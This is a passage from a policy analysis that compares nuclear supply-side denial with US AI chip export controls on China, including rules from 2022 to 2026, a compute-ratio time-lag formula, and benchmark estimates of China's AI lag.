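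Miller's result has a weakness too, because it rests on few cases. His percentages imply only about 15 new weapons programs in the whole period, and just one, Argentina's, began in a country with a working power reactor. With so few, a study could easily miss a moderate effect, and Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. He can say with more confidence that a large effect, of the kind many people had assumed, doesn't show up.

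He also suggests that reactors might restrain a state as well as help it, because an energy program attracts inspectors and spies. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments, analysts underestimated a country's weapons program 15 percent of the time if the country had an energy program and 52 percent of the time if it didn't. States pursuing a bomb were also about three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year if they had an energy program.

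The other restraint is leverage, the influence a supplier has because a buyer would suffer if supply stopped. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over their nuclear program, most said that Taiwan had to accept them. Nuclear plants would soon produce half of Taiwan's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden had planned its energy program to yield plutonium for weapons as well, but the program came to depend on American technology. That dependence became one of several reasons for Sweden not to build a bomb.

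Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) covers a much smaller set of transfers, enrichment and reprocessing technology and bomb designs, which he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. Miller lists it among the studies finding that states are more likely to pursue or acquire weapons when they receive such help. Israel, for instance, secretly built a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French assistance in the late 1950s and 1960s. This evidence is also hard to interpret, because states that already want a bomb are the most likely to ask for such help. Still, it is compatible with Miller's, because a power reactor doesn't come with a means of extracting bomb material. Together, the studies support refusing enrichment and reprocessing plants more strongly than they support refusing nuclear trade in general. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has made roughly this distinction since 1976.

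### How much of the record denial can claim

Most countries without a bomb probably lack one because they were not interested. Many never tried, including some with strong industries and dangerous neighbors, such as Finland and West Germany. Others built centrifuges and stopped. Supply controls may have deterred a few governments that would otherwise have tried, but there is no good way to count them.

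The case that denial worked is stronger for the states that did try to acquire nuclear weapons. In the 1970s, the United States objected to sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller judges that it at least partly succeeded in every case, either stopping the sale or securing stronger safeguards. Pakistan still built a bomb and Iran became a hedger, while Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons.

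South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for their defense, and Miller thinks American threats to abandon them or cut off aid were central to their decisions. Pakistan had less to lose. The United States imposed sanctions on it in the late 1970s, then waived them when it put other priorities first. Five cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that refusing to sell a plant worked best against states that the United States could also hurt in other ways.

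Denial mattered as well as alliances and sanctions. Gheorghe argues that threats tend to fail if a state can still buy what it needs from someone else. If France had delivered the reprocessing plant, the United States would have had to persuade South Korea to close a working plant, which is harder than persuading it to do without one. Miller thinks American sanctions are not very effective at making states give up their programs, but may slow a program until the state has a new leader or a safer neighborhood and changes its mind. Denial can delay a program in the same way.

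On this evidence, supply controls did much to delay determined states and contributed to the decisions of the few that gave up under pressure. None of these cases shows that controls alone permanently kept a determined state from getting the bomb. Libya comes closest, but its own institutions also held it back, and it took diplomacy to end the program.

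## How chip denial is meant to hold back a rival that already has the technology

American officials use chip controls to preserve a lead over China rather than to delay a first weapon. They have not always agreed on how large that lead should be.

In a September 2022 speech published by the White House, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" for key technologies. It had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors, so what it was willing to sell could improve as its own technology did. Sullivan said this was no longer enough, and that for technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips, the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

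Sullivan argued that computing drives military modernization as well as economic growth, and that the United States faced a competitor determined to overtake it. He also thought recent controls on Russia had shown what denial could do, since by his account they had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment.

Under the earlier sliding scale, an official could say that a lead of two generations was enough. The new aim of a lead "as large as possible" sets no sufficient size, so any sale that helps China catch up counts against that aim.

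### What officials say the controls are for

Three weeks after Sullivan's speech, BIS issued the first of the chip rules. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, described a narrower purpose that month at an event held by CNAS, a Washington think tank (transcript published as *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022). He said the controls were "purely about national security" and denied that they were meant to destroy China's economy. He wanted to deny China chips for the best sensors, radar and precision-guided weapons, and for AI that it was already using to suppress its own population. Chinese companies could go on making older chips for washing machines and airbags.

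Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, asked Estevez whether he had weighed the harm to China's economy, which might exceed the harm to its military. Estevez replied that the economic harm could be a consideration but that national security would override it.

Estevez and Sullivan don't necessarily contradict each other, since an official who cares only about the military may still want the largest possible lead in chips that ordinary companies also use. Klumpp and Hensing (2024), in *"As Large of a Lead as Possible"?*, compared the Biden administration's policies with its favorite slogan, "small yard, high fence", which promised strict controls on a few technologies, and concluded that Sullivan's phrase described the policies better. The administration had never clearly defined national security or explained what made a technology critical, and it also hoped for jobs,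 profits and economic leverage.

Later statements from the Biden years differ on whether the aim was a military lead or a general one. BIS said that its October 2023 rules restricted chips "critical for military advantage". But the December 2024 rules were aimed at delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry, according to a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Those aims amount to seeking a general lead, even if the reason for wanting it is military.

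Under President Trump, the policy has looked more like a managed gap, in which the United States sells China good chips but withholds the best. The administration has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case, while Trump has repeatedly supported keeping the next generation, Blackwell, from China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia is now selling Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The H200 is therefore two generations behind, about the gap that the old sliding scale allowed.

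The rule of November 2026 is harder to classify. Its stated purpose, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is to make it harder for companies from China and other countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. The dangers it lists are mostly military or intelligence matters, such as better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It exempts the systems that recommend products and posts on shopping sites and social media, on the grounds that these don't pose the same threat. A government trying to hold back China's whole economy would have little reason for that exemption. Judging by its text, the rule is meant to hold back China's most advanced models, whoever trains them.

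Trade has also affected how firmly officials apply the controls. Estevez said in 2022 that his office did not balance trade against national security. But in November 2026, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under criminal investigation over diverted chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. Officials in both administrations have wanted China's best AI to stay behind America's, but they have disagreed about how far behind and how much to sacrifice other goals to keep it there.

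### The rules since October 2022

The rule of October 7, 2022 restricted both what China could buy and what it could make. It covered the most powerful chips for AI and supercomputers, including those made abroad with American technology, so TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, could no longer make such chips for Chinese designers. The rule also restricted the tools for making advanced chips and the components China would need to build those tools itself. Americans now needed permission to help run the most advanced Chinese production lines.

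A year later, BIS tightened the controls with two more rules, one on chips and one on the equipment for making them (*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). Companies now needed a license to send advanced chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule didn't say whether this included chips that a Chinese company only rented, and many companies assumed that rented chips weren't covered. As companies built data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to serve Chinese customers, those countries were soon among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

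In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended licensing to the whole world, with different terms for different groups of countries. A customer could receive about 1,700 advanced GPUs a year without a license. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The replacement it promised took 18 months.

BIS filed that replacement on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule limits remote access for Chinese companies to 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 334 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chips. BIS counts data centers together if they are linked to work as one. Data centers that already provided more than the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a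 license, and BIS will decide applications case by case.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to divert them. American companies that operate in those countries are exempt if the shipments are reported. Holland & Knight lists a further license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. The rule also gives foreign factories fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a Chinese designer falls outside the controls.

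BIS maintains that much of this was already illegal. It reads the October 2023 rule as having always covered chips abroad if a Chinese company bought them indirectly or used more than half of a data center's computing power. But BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider doesn't ship the customer anything. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give the agency authority over remote access. The House has passed such a bill. This history could help a company that challenges the new rule in court.

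Congress may soon go further. In early December 2026, its leaders agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defense authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports that the bills had changed little but were not yet law.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions on remote access.
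- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools, including those of Dutch and Japanese companies. American officials would negotiate with allies first and then impose the controls abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would require a means of tracking advanced chips sent overseas, so that officials could tell if they ended up in China.

An 18-month ban would let Congress block Blackwell sales now without deciding whether to block them permanently. If later administrations let such bans expire as newer chips appeared, the result would again resemble a sliding scale.

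### How a shortage of chips slows a laboratory

Two hypothetical laboratories use the same type of chip and have equally good algorithms (methods for building and training models). The leader has 100,000 chips and the rival has 20,000.

Suppose the leader trains a model on all of its chips for 90 days. The same training run would take the rival 450 days. The rival could wait that long, but the leader could do four more runs in the meantime. So the rival will probably settle for a smaller run, with fewer parameters, less training data, or both. Since larger runs have generally produced more capable models, the rival's model will probably be less capable.

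The rival will also learn more slowly. Before a large training run, researchers test ideas in smaller ones, such as whether a new mix of data helps. If each trial takes 1,000 chips for a week, the leader can do 100 a week and the rival 20. Better judgment about which ideas to try could make up for some of this gap, but not all of it, because some improvements only show up in trials too large for the rival to run.

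A chip that is answering users' requests can't also train the next model, so a laboratory with too few chips has to turn users away, give them a smaller model or slow down its research. If it turns users away, it loses revenue that could have bought more chips. A shortage also limits how many copies of a model a government can run at once for its agencies or armed forces.

Releasing a model with open weights avoids part of this last problem, because users can run it on their own chips. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, many small and medium-sized American businesses use Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap. American chip controls don't limit how much computing power those businesses can use. But the developer may earn little from users who run its model themselves.

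### From a compute ratio to a time lag

The compute ratio can be converted into a time lag if both sides are improving at a steady rate. A model's capability depends on how much compute went into it and how efficiently the algorithms used that compute. Researchers often call the product of the two effective compute.

Let R be the compute ratio, and let G be the factor by which effective compute grows each year. If the two laboratories have the same algorithms, the rival has 1/R of the leader's effective compute. To reach the leader's present level, the rival has to grow by a factor of R. After L years it will have grown by a factor of G^L, so it catches up with that level when G^L = R. Taking logarithms gives:

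L = ln R / ln G

For example, suppose that each year compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Then G is 5 × 3 = 15. If the leader has five times as much compute, the lag is ln 5 / ln 15 = 0.59 years, or about 7 months. If the leader has ten times as much, the lag is about 10 months.

| Yearly growth in effective compute (G) | Lag if R = 2 | Lag if R = 5 | Lag if R = 10 |
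|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 15 | 3 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 30 | 2 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 100 | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |

When G is 15, doubling the ratio from 5 to 10 adds about 3 months to the lag rather than doubling it, and going from 10 to 20 adds another 3. A government that wants as large a lead as possible therefore has to raise the ratio by more for each extra month. Likewise, a rival that buys enough chips to double its supply while the leader's plans stay the same shortens the lag by only about 3 months.

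The table also shows that a given compute ratio gives the leader a shorter lead in months when AI progresses faster. With ten times the compute, the leader is 17 months ahead if G is 5 but only 6 months ahead if G is 100. The rival has a tenth of the leader's effective compute in both cases, but six months might be too short for a government to do anything useful with its lead, even if AI advances a great deal in that time.

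A government can raise R by helping its own laboratories as well as by restricting the other side's. Klumpp and Hensing call these the "promote" and "protect" parts of the Biden agenda. Doubling American compute raises R by the same amount as halving China's. But halving China's compute would also reduce what China can do with AI today, while doubling America's would leave that unchanged and might speed up AI development for everyone.

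The formula also gives a rough estimate of the lead that a generation of chips provides. By the National Law Review's figures, a B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and an H200 about 15,800, a ratio of 2.3. If the leader had B200s and the rival had the same number of H200s, the leader would be less than 4 months ahead when G is 15. The rival could remove that advantage by buying 2.3 times as many H200s, though it would need more electricity and more equipment to connect them. A managed gap therefore requires limits on both the number and the performance of the chips the rival can buy.

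### What the formula leaves out

The calculation assumes that the two sides' compute grows equally fast. If the rival's compute only doubles each year while its algorithms still become three times as efficient, its G is 6. A rival that starts with a fifth of the leader's compute then needs about 11 months, instead of 7, to reach the leader's present level. It also falls further behind, because the leader's compute still grows fivefold each year, and after one year the leader has 12.5 times as much compute as the rival, up from 5 times. This is a reason to control chipmaking tools as well as chips, since refusing to sell chips reduces what China has now, but refusing to sell tools could slow the growth of its own supply.

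R also has to be the compute ratio between the competing laboratories, which may differ from the ratio between their countries. Chung's estimate that the United States has roughly ten times as many advanced chips as China would imply a lag of about 10 months if G were 15 and each country had one laboratory. If instead five American laboratories and two Chinese ones each had an equal share of their country's chips, each American laboratory would have only four times as much compute as each Chinese one, and the lag would fall to about 6 months. China could therefore shorten the lag without obtaining more chips by concentrating the ones it has in one laboratory.

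Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that both sides get new algorithms at the same time, since laboratories keep some of their methods secret. If the rival learned of each improvement six months late, the leader's algorithms would be about 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's. With a compute ratio of 5 and a G of 15, the rival would then lag by between 9 and 10 months. Preserving a lead therefore depends partly on keeping algorithms secret, which export controls on chips don't do.

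### How a rival can catch up without buying more chips

A laboratory with fewer chips can partly make up for the shortage by finding better algorithms. If the rival's algorithms were twice as efficient as the leader's, a fivefold disadvantage in compute would have the effect of a 2.5-fold one, and the lag would fall from 7 months to 4. A shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to look for such improvements, but it also limits how many experiments they can run. The advantage lasts only while the leader can't copy it. If a laboratory publishes its methods, as some Chinese developers do, the leader can use them with five times the compute.

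A rival can also use distillation, which means sending the leader's model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. This can cost much less than discovering how to produce such good answers independently. The rival's lag then depends partly on how soon the leader lets people use its best model and how well it detects customers who are collecting answers for training. Chip controls may still slow the rival somewhat, because it needs compute to train on the answers and to serve the finished model. Distillation is also better suited to following a leader than to passing one, since the rival learns from a model that already exists.

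The rival can also rent the chips it isn't allowed to buy. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to figures Singh cites from Nikkei Asia. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a post on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. A post is weaker evidence than an official finding. If he is right, the companies must have rented the chips or obtained them through a third party, because Nvidia can't legally sell them to China.

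If the November 2026 rule ended all renting and China lost a quarter of its compute as a result, the formula suggests that the ratio against China would rise by a third, whatever it was to begin with. When G is 15, that would add a little over a month to the lag. Losing a third of its compute would add a little under two months. These are small gains for a rule that affects data centers all over the world, but the effect on a particular laboratory could be much larger. One that rents three quarters of its compute would be set back by about 6 months.

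The rule won't end all renting, because a data center can serve Chinese customers up to the limit without its suppliers needing a license. A Chinese laboratory could perhaps rent 300 Blackwells from each of several unconnected data centers. That would be of little use for one large training run, in which thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly, but more useful for small experiments and for answering users' requests, which can take place in many locations at once. The National Law Review also points out that the text doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips haven't been exported. A Chinese company can still rent computing power there, although American authorities could cut it off more easily than computing power in Malaysia.

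## How the lead over China is measured and what the measurements show

Nuclear suppliers can count the states that have the bomb, but the United States can only estimate its lead over China in AI, and the estimate depends on which measure it uses. Preventing acquisition and preserving a lead also differ in whether success can be final and in how much a single failure matters.

| | Preventing acquisition | Preserving a lead |
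|---|---|---|
| What to count | States that get a first weapon, and how close others are to one | Months between the best models, computing power, chips, or use of AI |
| Reference point | Fixed: one working weapon | Moving: wherever the leader is now |
| Can success be final? | Sometimes, if a state loses interest for good | No, because the rival can go on catching up |
| Cost of a single failure | One more nuclear state, usually for good | Usually a small part of the lead, which the leader may regain |

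Pakistan's bomb was a failure of supply-side controls that later refusals to export could not undo. Only one of the ten states that got nuclear weapons has given them up. If smugglers get a shipment of Nvidia chips into China, the American lead shrinks a little, but officials can still stop the next shipment.

The American lead also depends on how fast American laboratories advance, so it could shrink even if the controls worked perfectly, or grow even if they did nothing. Measuring the lead is therefore only the first step in judging the controls.

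### Months behind the best American models

The usual measure of the lead is the time lag between American and Chinese models. Evaluators test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. They then find the American model that a new Chinese model matches and compare the two release dates.

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure China's lag on each day since 2023, it finds the last day when the best American score was no higher than the best Chinese score so far, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The lag was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

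Epoch AI also compares open-weight models from all countries with the best closed ones. In October 2025, it put the average lag at three months, and since January 2026 it has found an average of four. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, so these figures are also a rough guide to China's position. They may be lower than the seven-month average because American companies have also released strong open-weight models.

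The size of the lead depends on where the count begins. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, but no American model clearly passed Kimi's score until Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November. Kimi K2.6 came eight months after GPT-5, but the lead is five months by Epoch's method, which counts from the day an American model moved ahead.

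The gap can also differ depending on whether it is measured in months or points. The average gap between open-weight and closed models since January 2026 was 8 points. The best models gain about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is about seven months of progress, although the gap measured in time is four months. The two figures can differ because models improve in jumps. For example, an American laboratory may have taken a large lead only four months ago.

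### What government evaluators found

The US government has its own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency. NIST says the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to test Chinese models. Commerce also runs the chip controls, so CAISI is not wholly disinterested, but it publishes its methods.

CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model gets the question right is:

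p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of answering a question correctly when its ability, θ, equals the question's difficulty, δ. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results and can then place all the models on one scale. It gives equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

Using this method, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5 and therefore about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months.

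The choice of tests explains most of this difference. On a public set of mathematics problems, V4 Pro got 97 percent right and GPT-5.5, then the newest OpenAI model, got 100 percent. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Public tests can make a model look better than it is because its developer may have trained it on similar problems, or because the problems have become so easy that good models and better ones score about the same. A developer can also choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its tests in advance.

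The same thing happened with GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai put its coding ability between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would have meant a lag of at most two months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months. On the unpublished programming test, it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

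GLM-5.2 was closer to the American models in cyber, which covers finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. CAISI judged it similar to Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached the same result on 70 short tasks of its own. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them, and it warns against applying the figures outside cyber.

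AISI also didn't know whether the gap would stay this small. Two American models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever seen. The Chinese models it tested had matched only the level reached before those jumps.

### Kimi K3 and the lead in late 2026

In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, which means writing the parts of a website that users see. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind.

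The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a test of 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times each. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests, so Chinese models were still improving, but they remained well below the level American models had reached that spring.

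The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind overall, with six months as his best guess. He added that the gap in months had shrunk but "the months are denser now". If progress is faster, a six-month lag covers a larger difference in ability than it used to, so a shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese models are closer to American ones in ability.

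Rankings also change quickly. Soon after its release, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. By mid-September it was ninth because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The lead therefore looks unusually small right after a big Chinese release and unusually large right after a big American one.

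In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the performance gap had fallen to about 3 percent, the lowest on record. A percentage like this can be misleading whichever test it comes from. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 scored about 5 percent lower than GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week, but at 14 points of progress a year, that difference amounts to more than six months.

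By late November the gap looked wider. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. These scores aren't directly comparable with the July ranking because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which lowered Chinese scores somewhat. The article also cites an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and forecasts that the gap could grow to nine months.

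Most of the independent estimates for 2026 fall between four and eight months. They don't show a clear trend over the year, since the lag in cyber had narrowed by July and the overall lag may have widened by November. They cover only models that companies have released or let the evaluators test, so a laboratory on either side could have a better model that it hasn't shared.

### Computing power and chips

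Another way to measure the lead is to compare the computing power on each side. Chung estimates that there are ten American chips for every Chinese one, which seems a far larger lead than half a year. This estimate may count only the chips inside China, leaving out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress expects rented chips to provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. If Chung's figure excludes them, adding rented chips of similar quality would lower the ratio from 10 to about 7.5. The institute expects their share to reach one-third a year later, which would lower the ratio to under 7.

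Some estimates for individual models give much larger ratios. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged to be the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. Epoch also estimates that xAI used about 120 times as many for Grok 4, released four months earlier, and that OpenAI used about 16 times as many for GPT-5, released three months earlier, but it marks both figures as speculative. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145, Grok 4 scored 147 and GPT-5 scored 150.

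These scores are much closer than the difference in computing power would suggest. One reason is that a follower needs less compute than a leader. Egan (2025) explains in *Global Compute and National Security* that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months. But this would save a laboratory only about 30 percent over four months, which does little to explain a 120-fold difference. Perhaps Moonshot had unusually efficient methods, xAI used its chips wastefully, or Moonshot learned from other companies' models. Comparing training runs also leaves out the compute each side spent on experiments.

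The quality of Chinese chips is a third measure. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware. That gives it a TPP of about 8,000, so a Chinese laboratory would need about two Ascends to replace one Nvidia H200 and four or five to replace a B200. Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, does roughly 17 to 25 times as many operations a second as the Ascend at lower precision, has twice the memory and can fetch data about five times as fast.

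A chip's specifications don't show how well it works in practice. A laboratory that links four weaker chips to replace a strong one loses some of their computing power moving data between them. Software also matters, and Singh reports that large Chinese companies other than DeepSeek still rely heavily on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, to train their models. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 series in 2027. If it succeeds, that will be better evidence of how good Huawei's chips are than their specifications.

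Output matters as well as quality, and China is well placed to run large numbers of inefficient chips because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China is limited mainly by its supply of advanced chips and memory, where it is still far behind, and that more power stations wouldn't help Chinese laboratories much until they had more good chips.

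### Use in the economy and the armed forces

A model affects a country's economy or military only if people use it. If the controls exist mainly to hold back China's military, as Estevez said in 2022, the most relevant measure is what Chinese forces can do with AI, which is also the hardest for outsiders to observe. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), which the Chinese news site Huxiu published in translation, judges that leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. But the military has not deployed them widely, because they use a lot of energy and respond slowly. The report puts China's lag in model capability at 3 to 12 months.

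An army that uses a year-old model in every headquarters could gain more from AI than one that has the best model in only a few laboratories. Chip controls might still limit such wide use, but measuring how far Chinese models lag behind American ones would not show this effect.

In business, price may matter more than a lead of a few months in capability. The CNAS report finds that Chinese models cost as little as one seventeenth of the price of similar American ones on platforms such as OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models. It also says that Chinese AI is moving into manufacturing, energy and cars. In AISI's simulated network attacks, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far. A customer with simple needs may reasonably prefer the cheapest model.

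It's not obvious how to credit this kind of use. When an American company runs a Chinese open-weight model in an American data center, the Chinese developer gains a user and perhaps some influence, but the model runs on American chips. Plans can also be mistaken for results. Qian thinks many claims about China's strengths in AI are based on policy documents rather than achievements, or on a few striking examples that don't represent the whole country.

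### How much of the gap the controls explain

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how far behind China would be without them. Epoch's data do not allow a simple before-and-after comparison, because they begin in January 2023, three months after the first chip rule.

The United States would probably have a lead even without the controls. Its laboratories employ many more people and pay them more. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, by Qian's figures, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. The controls could have caused some of this advantage. Qian thinks that Chinese laboratories find it harder to attract researchers from the United States partly because a shortage of compute leaves less freedom to try out ideas.

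The time-lag formula gives a rough estimate of how much the controls might add to China's lag. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the controls have halved the compute of Chinese laboratories, they account for about three months of the lag, so without them China would be about four months behind instead of seven. The halving is an assumption, and the real figure depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have wanted and been able to afford.

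Chinese laboratories have described the shortage themselves. Egan reports that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said that money "has never been the problem for us" and that the bans on advanced chips were the problem. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported in November 2026 that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. These statements are useful evidence, but they are not neutral, since a laboratory can blame a shortage for disappointing work or cite one to win government support. They are also little help in judging the size of the effect, because a laboratory may badly want more chips and still be only a few months behind.

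The fall in China's lag since 2024 also does not settle whether the controls help preserve the lead, because the lag might have fallen faster without them, and controls on new chips take time to have an effect while laboratories still have old ones. China passed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after its release. By 2026 most estimates of the lag were half that or less, even though BIS had tightened the rules several times. Egan expected in July 2025 that the gap would widen as the controls increasingly hindered China, but a year later the lag in cyber capabilities had shrunk.

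### Whether denial failed or Chinese laboratories evaded it

A small gap can mean that chips matter less than American officials thought, in which case stricter enforcement would achieve little. It can also mean that Chinese laboratories got the chips despite the controls, and stricter enforcement might then achieve a lot.

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had come out a little more than four months earlier. DeepSeek also used much less compute than Western developers of similar models. Some people took this as a sign that compute, and therefore control over chips, mattered less than before, but Egan argues that R1's efficiency fits the known trend of falling costs. She expects that a country with more compute will still train the strongest models, run them for more people and do more experiments.

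Egan also mentions a widespread belief that R1 drew on OpenAI's work, through either distillation or informal conversations. In September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation. If the agencies are right, the gap is small partly for reasons that have little to do with chips, and American companies could widen it by protecting their models better, even if the chip controls didn't change.

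DePue claims that Chinese companies trained their latest models on Blackwell chips. If this is true, it would point to evasion of the controls. It also suggests that leading Chinese laboratories thought banned chips were worth the trouble of getting, which supports the view that chips matter, and that the controls had not kept those chips from the companies that wanted them most. Supporters of controls can conclude that the United States should enforce them, while critics can conclude that it is unable to.

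The November 2026 rule may be a better test because it targets rented compute, a large share of China's supply. If the Institute for Progress is right about that share and the rule works, the gap should widen over the following year. Early reports point that way. Besides Z.ai's delays, Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that Asian data centers now have spare capacity. But existing data centers have until mid-February 2027 to get licenses, so the rule could have caused the delays only if providers turned customers away before that deadline.

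Anthropic also strengthened its defenses against distillation in October, and American laboratories have released better models over the same period. If the gap does grow to nine months, each of these changes could be part of the reason. If laboratories that relied heavily on rented chips fall further behind than those that didn't, that would suggest that chip controls contributed, since better American models and stronger defenses against distillation should affect both groups.

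People looking at the same evidence disagree about whether the United States has kept its lead. After Kimi K3 came out, Axios described the lead as erased. Two months later, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times. Qian, however, points out that Epoch's index has consistently shown China behind, and she thinks Americans overreact to signs of Chinese progress because they fear losing a race.

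Part of the disagreement is about how large the lead should be. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted stricter controls how far ahead of China would be far enough, and none seemed to have a clear answer. An official who wants time to fix security flaws before China has the same cyber capabilities could count a six-month lead as a success. An official who wants the largest possible lead could never conclude from any measurement that the controls had done enough.

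## Earlier attempts to stay ahead of a rival by denial

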